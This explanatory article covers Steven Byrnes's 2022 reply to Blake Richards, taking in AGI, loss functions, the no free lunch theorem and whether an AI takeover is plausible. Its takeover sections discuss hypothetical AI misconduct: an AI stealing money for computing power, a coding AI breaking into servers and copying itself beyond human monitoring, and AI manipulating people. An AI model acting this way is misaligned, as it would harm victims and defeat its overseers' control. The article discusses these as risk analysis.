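# Steven Byrnes's reply to Blake Richards on general AI, its risks and loss functions

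## Who are Byrnes and Richards, and what were they arguing about?

*Response to Blake Richards* is an essay that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published on the forum LessWrong on July 12, 2022. It answers a podcast interview with Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher in Montreal, who did not find "artificial general intelligence" a coherent concept and did not expect machines to take over. Byrnes agreed with much of the interview, including nearly everything Richards said about making AI systems larger. He disagreed about general AI and its risks, and he thought Richards's own research pointed to a problem that Richards had not discussed.

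### The basic terms

A *learning algorithm* is a procedure that adjusts a system's internal numbers, called parameters, based on experience. To do this, it needs a *loss function* (also called a cost function), a formula that takes the current parameters and returns one number, which is lower when the system does better. On *Interview with a Neuroscientist*, a podcast from Numenta, a company that models the neocortex, Richards defined learning as anything that reduces a loss function.

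Suppose a program predicts how many minutes a walk will take. Its single parameter, *w*, is the number of minutes per kilometer, and it has one example to learn from, a two-kilometer walk that took 24 minutes. For that walk, the program predicts 2*w*. A common choice of loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 24)². When *w* is 10, the prediction is 20 minutes and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is 4(2*w* − 24) = −16. A negative slope means that raising *w* lowers the loss, so the algorithm raises *w* by a tenth of the slope's size, to 11.6. Now the prediction is 23.2 minutes and the loss is 0.64. A second step brings *w* to 11.92 and the loss to about 0.03, and further steps bring *w* closer to 12, where the loss is zero.

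The same steps work with a different loss. A designer who wanted ten minutes' slack could score the predictions against 34 minutes instead of 24, and *w* would then end up at 17. The designer chooses the loss separately from the learning algorithm, and Byrnes relies heavily on that fact.

Following the slope downward is called *gradient descent*. Richards compares it to a blind person getting down a hill by feeling which way the ground falls, though in a neural network the hill may have ten million dimensions. *Backpropagation* is the standard way to compute the slope for every parameter of a many-layered network at once. The network first processes an input from front to back, then a second pass carries the error backward through the layers to work out how much each parameter contributed to it.

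For a system that acts, the usual measure is a *reward function*, a rule that scores what the agent does or experiences. In Richards's example, the video game Pong, the measure is the average score earned by a strategy, which specifies what the player would do in response to every possible screen. Since higher is better here, reward is a loss with its sign flipped, and Byrnes counts reward functions as loss functions. He cares about them more than any other kind. He says everybody agrees that the brain also reduces its errors in predicting what it will sense next, but he thinks reward has more to do with a person's motives.

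*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has no agreed definition, which is part of the dispute. Byrnes means an AI that can work out how to do new things, including by inventing tools, not one that is good at every conceivable task. *Alignment* means getting an AI to try to do what its designers intend. Because this definition concerns what the AI is trying to do rather than how well it does it, a chess program that keeps losing may still be aligned, while a program that skillfully pursues a goal nobody asked for is not.

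### Two research programs

Richards is an associate professor at McGill University, in computer science and in neurology and neurosurgery, and a core member of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. According to The Transmitter's *Blake Richards*, he led the work on a "deep-learning framework" for neuroscience, published in 2019. Researchers using the framework study a brain circuit through the questions an engineer would ask about an artificial network: which objective it optimizes, what rule changes its connections, and how it is wired. One of his co-authors on the paper, listed in CIFAR's *Blake Richards*, was the Mila scientist Yoshua Bengio. Richards and Bengio disagreed about AI risk in *The Economist* in 2023.

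Richards told Numenta that he strongly believes the brain improves every stage of its processing to reduce its cost functions, much as a deep network does. But backpropagation, the method deep networks use, needs separate forward and backward passes, and he sees no evidence that brains make them. His laboratory has worked on how the brain could learn without separate passes. His proposal concerns pyramidal neurons, the principal cells of the forebrain. Much of the feedback to such a cell arrives at its apical dendrite, a branch that extends toward the surface of the brain. If the cell can work out its own part of the cost function's slope there, it can learn while the rest of the cell carries on with its ordinary processing, and the brain needs no separate backward pass. Richards offers this as a hypothesis. He is "personally convinced" that brains do something like gradient descent, but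 he has not shown that they do.

Byrnes trained as a physicist and works in Boston as a research fellow of the nonprofit Astera, where he focuses on the brain's algorithms. His question begins roughly where Richards's would end. If somebody works out how the brain learns and builds a machine that learns the same way, how do people keep it from doing terrible harm? He had already answered at length in *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts that began in January 2022, and much of his reply to Richards is a short version of that answer. In the series, he describes brain-like AGI as an ongoing project that may well be completed within a decade or two, and says that nobody has a good technical plan for avoiding accidents with the result.

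### The interview and the reply

The interview took place on *The Inside View*, a podcast on which Michaël Trazzi asks researchers where they think AI is going. On June 14, 2022, Trazzi posted excerpts to LessWrong, where many people who worry about AI write. He did not agree with everything Richards said, but he wanted people with these worries to understand which of their arguments a researcher outside their circle accepts, and what might change such a person's mind.

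One of the first readers to respond dismissed the remarks about AGI outright, believing Richards had defined generality so strictly that not even humans would qualify. Another then supplied a passage missing from the excerpts, in which Richards grants that an intelligence as general as a human's is possible and that a somewhat more general one may be. Trazzi regretted the cut and posted the whole passage.

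Byrnes's essay appeared exactly four weeks after the excerpts. It quotes the disputed passage at length and argues against it, in a friendlier tone than that first thread. Byrnes has read lots of Richards's papers and finds them "always very interesting". He ends by inviting Richards to work on the safety problem himself, adding that there is funding for it.

### What they agree on

In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes writes that he and Richards fully agree that an AI can do anything a human brain can do. Richards had told Trazzi that humans are a proof of concept for intelligence that broad.

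Richards also doesn't think that engineers must copy the brain's cells. In *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines), with Prof. Blake Richards* (2023), an episode of the Super Data Science Podcast, he separated low-level biology, which he thinks AI can ignore, from certain brain functions, which he thinks it has to reproduce. One such function is episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's life, which he said the language models of the time lacked. His precedent was the convolution, an operation that helps an image-recognition network spot an object wherever it appears in the picture. The brain's visual system can also do this, but by other means.

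Byrnes distinguishes understanding the brain well enough to build something that learns like it from understanding the brain completely. He compares the first to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, and the second to also knowing what every part of the trained network does and the physics of the chips it runs on. Richards told Numenta something very similar. In his view, people understand deep networks because they know what the networks optimize and by what algorithm, even though they cannot put the finished solution into readable words, and the brain may well be the same. This agreement matters because if a builder needs only the learning rules and the rough layout, brain-like AI does not have to wait for neuroscience to be finished.

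Both also start from the view that the cortex runs a learning algorithm during a person's lifetime, adjusting its parameters to reduce one or more losses. Byrnes says Richards firmly believes this, and the Numenta interview supports that reading. Byrnes thinks well over 90 percent of the human brain's volume learns this way, including the whole cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. He thinks the genome more or less hardcodes the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. These estimates are his own, and Richards may not share them.

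Byrnes wrote that he would echo "pretty much everything" Richards had said about scale. Richards thinks that making models bigger helps a great deal but will not be enough, and that someone will always have to choose the training data carefully. He also expects network architecture to keep mattering. He pointed to the transformer, the design behind language models such as GPT-3, and to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. He said both were invented in the previous five years, and that without them there would have been no GPT-3 and no DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. His personal bet was that the next big step would come from new ways of using transformers, or from combining self-attention, the transformer's central mechanism, with other things.

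How much this shows depends on what Richards meant. One reader of Trazzi's excerpts expected that an older architecture could have matched GPT-3 with significantly more parameters, data and computing power, but at a cost nobody would have paid by then. Trazzi thought Richards would agree about the economics but was unsure whether Richards meant anything stronger. If he meant only the economic point, a better architecture makes a capability affordable sooner, which is no reason to think that scaling up an older one would fail.

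Richards also doubted that AI models transfer skills as broadly as enthusiasts for scale hoped. He told Trazzi that large language models apply what they have learned to other language tasks very impressively, but that nobody had shown convincingly that they can do so for arbitrary tasks. He cited Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on many different kinds of task. He read DeepMind's data as showing that training on related tasks still helped more than training on everything. A LessWrong reader broadly confirmed the pattern in the same results, but called the claim trivial for any fixed number of tasks or training episodes, since more relevant data will then always give better results.

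He said he would reconsider and think that maybe scale is all you need if models grew without changes to their architecture or to how people feed them data, and nobody could find weird behavior in them however hard they tried.

The last of these technical themes is *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which of many causes led to a result. Inside a network, the causes are connections, and apical dendrites may help the brain solve this version of the problem. Over time, the causes are actions, and an agent may have to connect something it does today with an outcome that arrives in a month. Richards said in 2022 that AI systems could not do that. He also discussed the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a program that explores at random dies constantly. Researchers at Uber got past this with a program that returns to a point it has already reached and explores from there.

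Trazzi says that this difficulty came up mostly while Richards was describing his laboratory's research, and that it was not an argument that powerful AI is far away. There may be ways around the difficulty. Readers of the excerpts suggested that people or other AI systems could tell an agent which of its steps were useful, or that trainers could grade its reasoning as well as the outcome.

Byrnes reaches a different conclusion from much the same premises. Like Richards, he did not expect language models to transform the world, unless programmers with new insights made them more like agents. In the comments under his essay he predicted that they would be "moderately useful", as computers and video calls are. He worries about AI that learns as the brain does. He expects somebody to find what Richards sees as missing from current systems, and he names Richards among the people whose work is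 removing the technical barriers to brain-like AI.

### What they dispute

Two of the three disputes concern claims Richards himself made. He holds that an AI good at literally anything is impossible and that no single system will ever do everything people want. Byrnes answers that Richards is picturing a trained model with a fixed set of skills, when he should picture an agent that finds or builds whatever the task requires. Richards also fears people using AI for bad purposes far more than he fears AI "doing its own bad thing". Byrnes replies that the danger of misuse, however real, is no evidence about the danger of AI acting badly on its own.

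Byrnes raised the third dispute, over loss functions, himself. Richards had not argued in the interview that loss functions settle the question of alignment. Drawing on Richards's research, Byrnes argued that if neuroscientists discover how the brain's learning algorithms work, somebody can run them in a machine, and what the machine then tries to do will depend on loss functions that nobody yet knows how to choose. The direct objections came from commenters and other alignment researchers.

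It is unclear whether Richards ever replied. No commenter on the essay identifies as him, and searches for its title turned up no reply elsewhere. He has continued to discuss AGI and AI takeover with other audiences, so the 2022 interview is not the only source for his side of the first two disputes. On the third, the closest thing to an answer is what he told Numenta about the brain's own cost functions.

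## Can one AI be good at everything we want?

Richards thought no single AI could be good at everything we want. He first cited the *no free lunch theorem*, under which no learning algorithm outperforms all others on every possible task, so an AI that is "literally good at anything" cannot exist. But he added that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including "some really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs an AI to do. For the tasks people do care about, he said he had no proof, only an intuition. He suspected that Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner then at Meta, had a similar intuition.

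The intuition is that designers must decide where their system will "place its bets". The system may be as general as a human, or somewhat more general, but it won't do everything anyone could want. Richards expected separate systems for scientific discovery, robotics and conversation. He did not expect one system ever to predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat with you about your grandmother's latest visit. He also used this *specialization argument* to doubt that an AI good at writing code would improve itself into one good at everything else.

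### What the theorem rules out

No learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A small example with four inputs, A, B, C and D, shows why. Each input has a correct answer of yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible functions to learn. A learner sees the answers for A and B and has to guess the answers for C and D.

If the answers for A and B are both yes, four of the 16 functions fit what the learner has seen. One learner, the copycat, guesses that the answers for C and D are also yes. Another, the contrarian, guesses no for both.

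| Correct answers for C and D | Copycat (yes, yes) | Contrarian (no, no) |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 right | 0 right |
| yes, no | 1 right | 1 right |
| no, yes | 1 right | 1 right |
| no, no | 0 right | 2 right |

Each learner averages one right answer out of two, or 50 percent. So does any other learner, because for each unseen input the answer is yes in half of the remaining functions and no in the other half. This is true whatever the answers for A and B were, so every learner averages 50 percent over all 16 functions, the same as if it had never seen A and B.

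Now suppose the only functions that ever come up are the two constant ones, one that gives yes for every input and one that gives no. The copycat scores 100 percent on them and the contrarian scores zero. The copycat's high score is offset by an average of about 43 percent on the other 14 functions, but that doesn't matter if nobody ever needs those 14.

The theorem therefore does not settle Richards's second step. One learner can do very well on every problem people give it if the problems share a pattern that it exploits. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, makes the same point against people who think the theorem shows that general intelligence is impossible. Richards is not one of them. When a commenter under *Response to Blake Richards* complained that people misread the theorem, Byrnes replied that "Blake does not make that particular mistake". Byrnes had therefore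 cut a passage about the misreading from his draft, and he published the passage separately in December 2022.

When Trazzi asked, Richards supported the second step by pointing to the limits on transfer that he saw in language models and in Gato. These limits are evidence that skill at one thing doesn't automatically bring skill at another, but they are weaker evidence that one system can't have both. A network that learns about proteins a little less efficiently because it is also learning about traffic may still end up good at both. One reader of Trazzi's excerpts argued that humans specialize because their brains are limited, and that an AI with twice the capacity of a one-subject expert could be an expert in two subjects.

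### Doing a task or building something that does it

Byrnes opened his essay with a table of two mental pictures of AI, and he has since referred to them by their columns. The left-column picture is a trained model that performs the tasks it was trained for, like a more advanced GPT or AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The right-column picture is an agent. If it is asked to fold proteins and doesn't know how, it downloads AlphaFold. If AlphaFold doesn't exist, it starts reading papers and textbooks so that it can invent it.

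Byrnes suspected that Richards was picturing the left column even while saying "as general as a human", though he allowed that he might be wrong. His evidence was Richards's doubt that any system could fold proteins, manage traffic and manufacture materials. Byrnes asked instead whether a system could *build a system* for folding proteins, *build a system* for managing traffic, and so on, and thought that this no longer sounded impossible.

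Byrnes imagines giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the scientific literature, a cluster of computers and 30 years to produce a program that predicts protein structure as well as any in the world. On whether von Neumann could do it, Byrnes says, "I dunno! But maybe!" He says the same of a robot traffic guard, for which von Neumann also gets a robotics laboratory and money for technicians, and much the same of a factory for new materials. Although knowing how to fold proteins doesn't help with directing traffic, working out what sort of system would solve a problem and then getting it built takes much the same skills each time. Byrnes thinks any successful startup founder could confirm this. An AI can in principle run whatever calculations went on in von Neumann's head.

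This is a good answer to the claim that one system could never cover the whole list, but it is less useful to someone who wants the traffic managed this year. "Could build it in 30 years" is a much weaker claim than "can do it", and Byrnes says only "maybe" even to the weaker one. The difference matters more the longer the agent takes. For most purposes, an agent that can download AlphaFold in minutes can fold proteins, but one that needs decades to invent it can't in practice.

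Byrnes gives four reasons to expect that a machine would do better than von Neumann, and two of them, copying and speed, would let it finish work sooner. An AI busy with chemical simulations can copy itself, so that one copy hires staff while another looks for land. Byrnes also says silicon chips are 10,000,000 times faster than the brain, so even if engineers are 100,000 times worse than the brain at making many parts work at once, the AI would still think 100 times faster than a person. He assumed the 100,000 figure for the sake of argument. If he is right, 30 years of thought would take less than four months. Faster thinking would not speed up the construction of a factory, or any experiment that has to wait for a chemical reaction or a crop.

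Byrnes also expects AI to think better, not just faster. People can hold only ideas of limited complexity in mind at once, and he presumes that engineers will eventually run algorithms like the cortex's at 100 times the scale. He calls this the more speculative point and says his conclusion holds without it.

Byrnes's remaining reason is that AIs can work in teams. If the von Neumann AI is hopeless at advertising copy, it can train another AI modeled on the advertising man David Ogilvy and ask that one. Richards had raised the idea himself. He told Trazzi that society is good at both art and science because it calls on different people for each, and that AI could in principle work the same way, but he asked whether you would call that an AGI. Byrnes replied that he "would absolutely 100% call that an AGI".

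Byrnes has in mind one agent that decides which specialist AIs it needs, creates them and puts them to work. Whether the agent and its specialists count as one AI is partly a question of words. A company that employs a chemist and a traffic engineer can do both jobs, and its customers don't care that no single employee does both. If the agent and everything it calls on make up one system, Richards's prediction looks much less safe. If they don't, he can keep the prediction, but it no longer limits what AI can do for people. Who directs the specialists is a factual question, though. One participant in the discussion of Trazzi's excerpts gave the best case for specialists they could think of, though they didn't accept it. The argument was that nobody alive could build the latest iPhone from scratch, yet society builds it, so a society of many specialized AIs may be likelier than one AI that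 learns everything, and may come sooner. Those AIs might have many owners with different aims, whereas a single agent would direct the specialists Byrnes describes.

### The quarrel over the word "general"

Byrnes thinks people need to talk about right-column AI, so he wants a word for it, though he doesn't much mind which. He accepts "AGI" as long as "general" means "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", and not "universal", as in a general proof of a theorem. Other terms also have problems. For example, a "human-level" AI, to use the term he believes LeCun prefers, might think a thousand times faster than a human but have almost no sense of smell.

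LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had almost the same argument in public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun told a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. He said people only feel general, and gave chess as an example of something they are terrible at. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the point behind the no free lunch theorem, that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it learns. But he said the human brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he found it amazing that humans had invented chess at all.

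Two months later, LeCun's side of the case appeared at length in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people never have unlimited time, memory or attention. Within their real limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since, as the paper points out, it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than he does.

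That last fact also supports Byrnes's argument, because the people who write chess programs play far worse than their programs do, which shows that people can build systems for tasks they can't do themselves. A list of things humans do badly shows that humans are not universal, but neither Byrnes nor Hassabis claims that they are.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument about machines. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them (*negative transfer*), because the tasks compete for the network's capacity or require conflicting changes to its parameters. AlphaFold did so well because its designers built every part of it for proteins. They conclude that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than a specialist, unless it develops specialized parts. Many large models already process each query with a subset of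 their parameters suited to it.

The best system for predicting protein structures will probably be a specialist, or contain one. But Richards doubted, more broadly, that a single system would do everything on his list for you, and a system can do those things well without beating every specialist. An agent can also download AlphaFold and use it to predict protein structures.

The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend is also surprisingly close to what Byrnes calls AGI. They want AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure how fast it learns new skills. They refuse to call this "general", and they expect it to need a variety of models rather than a single design. But they distinguish AI that can already do tasks from AI that can learn to do them, and they choose learning, as Byrnes does. Their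 measure also addresses a gap in the von Neumann example, which doesn't take the 30 years into account.

A different objection is that the two columns are stages of one development. Byrnes reused the comparison in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short FAQ from 2024, where he wrote that ChatGPT was "definitely not" a right-column AI and that no such AI yet existed. A commenter doubted that the division was coherent, arguing that a language model with a longer memory for the task at hand, more kinds of input, better reasoning and a robot body would come to look like a new intelligent species, with no definite point at which it moved from one column to the other. Byrnes answered that the commenter was not the post's target audience. He said that most people who hear "like ChatGPT but better" imagine a chatbot that writes better essays, and he wanted to correct that picture.

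His reply doesn't refute the objection, and he had already said in 2022 that there was no sharp line between the columns. His argument that right-column AI is possible doesn't depend on one. But if the columns differ only in degree, it is much harder to be confident that language models won't become right-column AI.

### How general is AI now?

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Richards was still arguing on the Super Data Science Podcast that the concept of AGI isn't real. Others thought general AI had already arrived. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, wrote in 2026 that ChatGPT was not at human level in most ways but was clearly "general" in a way that earlier AI was not. She concluded that "AGI" had stopped being a useful term by 2022.

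Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) went further in their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and answered yes. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and they judge machines by their behavior, as people judge each other. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier requires adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026.

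This counts against part of Richards's prediction. He expected one AI for scientific discovery and another for conversation, but a single language model can now both work on scientific problems and hold a conversation.

It doesn't settle whether such models are AGI in Byrnes's sense. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that the commentary too hastily dismisses the idea that general intelligence requires agency. Chen and colleagues grant that language models don't form their own goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered when people asked. An oracle might well be intelligent, but it isn't a right-column AI, because it doesn't go out and get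 what it lacks. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes the commentary for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same thing.

Hassabis defended the generality of the human brain, but a month later he told an audience at Davos that current AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, Fortune (2026) reported. Benjamin Todd took a middle position in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), calling current AI "impressively general, but not yet AGI".

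Byrnes agrees that today's AI is not yet AGI. On July 20, 2026, he published a new account of what he means by the term. To make today's AI better at a task, he writes, people have to gather data, build training environments or change the algorithm, and the result is a new AI. With AGI, copies of a single design would learn every job in the economy by themselves. He compares this with the human brain, whose design has barely changed in 100,000 years, yet an ordinary person can learn to drive a car in a few hours. He finds the gap clearest in robotics. A cheap robot can do the laundry and make coffee when a person controls it, so the software is holding robots back.

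Whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job without its makers retraining it is a better criterion than the AlphaFold example from 2022, and people can check it one job at a time. An AI agent that finds, installs and runs a program it needs already does the easier half of the AlphaFold example, yet Byrnes keeps today's agents out of the right-hand column.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2022 essay anticipated that language models would use tools. The commenter had asked GPT about a herpesvirus protein, and it named two real programs for analyzing proteins and wrote up plausible results without running either one. The commenter thought using the tool was the only step GPT couldn't do at all, rather than did badly, and that a bigger GPT with more training in tool use and some clever prompting might "squeak over the threshold" of being general, with no other major advance. Byrnes called the question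 of whether a language model counts as general "just semantics", and forecast that such models would be about as useful as computers and video calls.

The commenter's forecast has held up better. Language models did learn to use tools, which did much to turn them into agents. Byrnes's forecast is hard to prove wrong, because computers are very useful. He also allowed an exception in case programmers with new insights made language models more like agents. But relying on that exception now would be awkward for him, because he still holds that AGI will need a different approach from language models. The commenter hasn't clearly won the argument over the word "general" either, because that depends on whether an AI counts as general once it can use tools or only once it can learn new jobs unaided.

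Richards's own test was whether scaling alone would leave no weird behavior to find. Developers never ran that experiment cleanly, because they kept changing what they trained models on and how. People who probed the models still found oddities in 2026. Chen and colleagues, who had every reason to play the problem down, wrote that models' confident fabrications were becoming less common but did not say they had stopped. A philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion noted that AI makes completely different kinds of mistakes from people.

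By that standard, Richards has no reason yet to change his mind about scale. But the test is a poor guide to generality. Readers of Trazzi's excerpts argued that an AI could speed up scientific research while still making the occasional silly mistake, and that many human mistakes would look just as laughable if a machine made them. No human would pass the test, yet Richards counts humans as proof that broad intelligence is possible.

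## Was Richards right not to fear an AI takeover?

Richards has made two different arguments against fearing a takeover. In 2022 he argued that AIs would be specialized, so an AI good at one thing would lack the other skills it needed to escape human control. In 2023 he relied more on ecology, arguing that a superintelligent AI would depend on people and would therefore look after them. The specialization argument has become much less convincing since he made it. The ecological argument has held up better, but it gives more reason to doubt that AI would exterminate people than to doubt that it would take over.

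### An AI that builds better AI

Richards used "singularity" to mean a runaway process in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which then designs an even smarter one. He told Trazzi that he rejected the assumption that each new version would be smarter in every area. A good coding AI might write a better coding AI, but he saw no reason why the new one should also be better at protein folding or causal reasoning. He accepted that people could keep improving AI with AI's help, and that a coding AI might produce separate AIs that were good at other things.

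Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied in the discussion of Trazzi's excerpts. He mostly agreed that making an AI better at coding doesn't necessarily make it better at anything else, but he didn't think this ruled out a singularity. He saw the argument for a singularity as resting on a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more "people", and more "people" to more ideas. If those "people" include AIs, they can be specialists. A coding AI that keeps producing better AI chemists, engineers and coders could drive the loop without being any good at chemistry itself.

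Shah also thought the case for AI risk doesn't depend much on self-improvement. It depends on AI becoming significantly more capable than humanity, which human researchers could bring about themselves. If Richards was right about self-improvement, people might get more warning, but AI could still become dangerous.

Skills have also turned out to be less separate than Richards expected. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a Google paper that Richards co-wrote, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) credit one training method with significant gains in both mathematics and programming. Developers first train a large model on a lot of data, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. The evidence that Chen and colleagues gathered also spans several fields. This doesn't prove that skill at coding *causes* skill at mathematics, since developers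 train for both. But for a takeover, it hardly matters why one system has both skills.

By November 2023, Richards had partly changed his view. He told the Super Data Science Podcast that he expected AI systems to be "broadly good at most of the things" by which people measure human intelligence, and that larger systems would keep improving across the whole range. He still rejected the concept of AGI, but that doesn't support his argument about self-improvement, which required the skills to stay in separate systems.

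### Does a takeover require manipulation?

Richards also applied his point about specialization to manipulation. He argued that an AI would have to know how to manipulate people to escape control, and he didn't think an AI that was really good at programming would be particularly good at that. He thought somebody would have to create an AI that specialized in manipulation.

Shah found it very plausible that the first coding AIs would be poor manipulators. But a coding AI could break into servers that people watch less closely and run copies of itself there, and the copies could learn and plan what to do next. The AI would need to understand that people were monitoring it and wouldn't like it achieving its goals, which takes much less insight than manipulating them. Richards also left a gap in his argument, because if a coding AI can produce AIs that are good at other things, one of them might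 be good at manipulating people.

Shah's route gets an AI out of its server but doesn't give it control of the world. To take over, the copies would probably need money, equipment and human help, and persuasion would make all of these easier to get.

Current models are already fairly persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. The researchers assigned the models' instructions at random and measured people's attitudes after the conversations. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Models were more persuasive under instructions that led them to make more factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

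The gain from special training fits Richards's hunch that persuasion is partly a separate skill. But the researchers could also make a general-purpose model more persuasive just by changing its instructions. The experiments measured political opinions, however, and changing someone's view of a tax is much easier than getting an engineer to switch off a safeguard.

Richards soon came to treat manipulation by AI as a present danger. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put people using AI to manipulate other people "perhaps foremost" among the real risks. They also supported research on manipulative behavior that emerges in AI systems without any engineer intending it. To counter manipulation, they proposed teaching people about AI and building protective software, as companies already do against phishing.

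### Misuse and accidents

In 2022, Richards most feared misuse and AI that picks up society's faults and amplifies them. He expected AI to "always reflect our own evils to us" rather than become a source of evil itself.

Byrnes worries that an AI could do harm without malice. In *Response to Blake Richards*, he imagines one that is motivated to invent a better solar cell. It realizes that more computing power would speed up its simulations, but it has no money to rent any, so it considers stealing the money. Nobody told it to steal. It may have got the idea from human writing, but the theft would still harm the victim.

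By 2023 Richards had largely conceded that such accidents could happen. He told the Super Data Science Podcast that misaligned AI systems might well do things in the near future that researchers hadn't anticipated, possibly with very negative consequences. But he called a rogue superintelligence that wiped out or enslaved humanity "a pretty wild hypothetical".

Richards wrote on Twitter that it was "kinda funny" to worry about superintelligence while people faced "dumb AI with super power over people's lives". Byrnes compared this to a lecturer telling an audience not to worry about rising sea levels because people are dying of heart disease. The audience would think the lecturer was nuts, he said, yet the same argument about AI gets solemn nods. Misuse and accidents can both be serious, and if anything he expected them to be serious together, because they share causes. For example, large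 trained models are very hard to inspect, which worsens both the problems with social media recommendations and the problem of controlling a future AGI.

This answers the tweet, but Richards made a better argument in his replies, which Byrnes also quotes. He thought superintelligence this century was unlikely enough, and irresponsible use of dumb AI likely enough, that the latter was much more worrying. Here he compares the sizes of two risks, which anyone with a limited budget has to do.

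Byrnes takes up that comparison in a footnote, where he supposes that out-of-control AGI has a 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people within 20 years, while dumb AI is certain to worsen inequality and erode democratic norms within one year. The expected number of deaths from AGI is then 800 million. It would still be a million if the probability were 1 in 8,000. At 1 in 8 billion it would be one, and Richards's priorities would look sensible. Byrnes imagines Richards objecting that the real chance is "1-in-a-gazillion", and welcomes the objection because they would then be arguing about the right thing. He says the 10 percent was only an example and that his best guess is "much higher than 10%".

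He doesn't defend that guess in the post. He summarizes the parts of his longer series about when AGI might arrive, what it would do and whether it is too early to work on the problem, and refers readers to the series. The dispute depends on a probability, but the post doesn't explain how to estimate it.

Even if people agreed on how likely an AI takeover is, they could still disagree about what to work on, because that also depends on how much the work would lower the risk. Richards and colleagues make a related point when they say that predicting how a superintelligence might manipulate people is intellectually interesting but offers no concrete way to prevent it.

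### Would a superintelligence need people?

The Noema essay responded to a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Richards and colleagues called extinction by a rogue superintelligence "not an impossibility" but extremely unlikely.

They first disputed the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed off three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. According to the essay, one species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting, or altering the environment, and AI currently threatens people in none of these ways.

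On the Super Data Science Podcast, Richards put the argument in terms of niches, the roles that species occupy in an ecosystem. He said that two species fight for dominance only if they occupy the same niche, and that otherwise natural selection favors species that complement each other. People mine the metals, make the chips and generate the electricity that AI runs on, so an AI that wanted to survive would seek "the preservation of the human species above all". The prospect of superintelligence therefore reassures him. He is more afraid of something unintelligent, like the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which launches Russia's nuclear weapons automatically if anyone attacks.

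Byrnes had used the idea of a niche a year earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the human niche includes living on every continent and inventing computers and nuclear weapons, and asked what would happen once AI could occupy it too. If AI becomes that capable, Richards's own rule implies that it will compete with humans.

The dependence may also be temporary. Richards and colleagues concede that if machines ran the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories and power plants, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were unnecessary and kill them. They expect such automation to take a long time because robotics advances more slowly than software. Until then, an AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive but not necessarily to obey them, just as a dairy farmer depends on cows without taking orders from them.

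Another difficulty comes from Richards's definition of intelligence, which he gave on the podcast as the ability to adhere to any norm. By that definition, a superintelligence could be very good at following a norm unrelated to its own survival, and it would then have no particular reason to protect the people it depended on. How an AI might come to have such a goal depends on its training.

### Would people see it coming?

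The essay's more practical argument is that any path to extinction passes through visible stages, or "checkpoints", at which people could stop. People would have to automate the economy, give AI control of weapons of mass destruction, or keep building data centers for it.

That is an advantage over a danger that arrives without warning, if people are willing to stop. Richards himself had doubts about this with weapons. He said on the podcast that military AI should only ever supplement human decisions, but he wasn't sure it would stay that way. The host, Jon Krohn, pointed out that jamming makes distant drones hard to control, which gives armies a reason to let the drones choose their own targets. Richards agreed, added that rivalry between states would increase the pressure, and said this did keep him up at night.

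Richards and colleagues also compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so if extinction were infinitely bad, even the tiniest chance of it would outweigh everything else. This objection doesn't apply to Byrnes's example, because he counts 8 billion deaths, a finite number, so his total shrinks with the probability.

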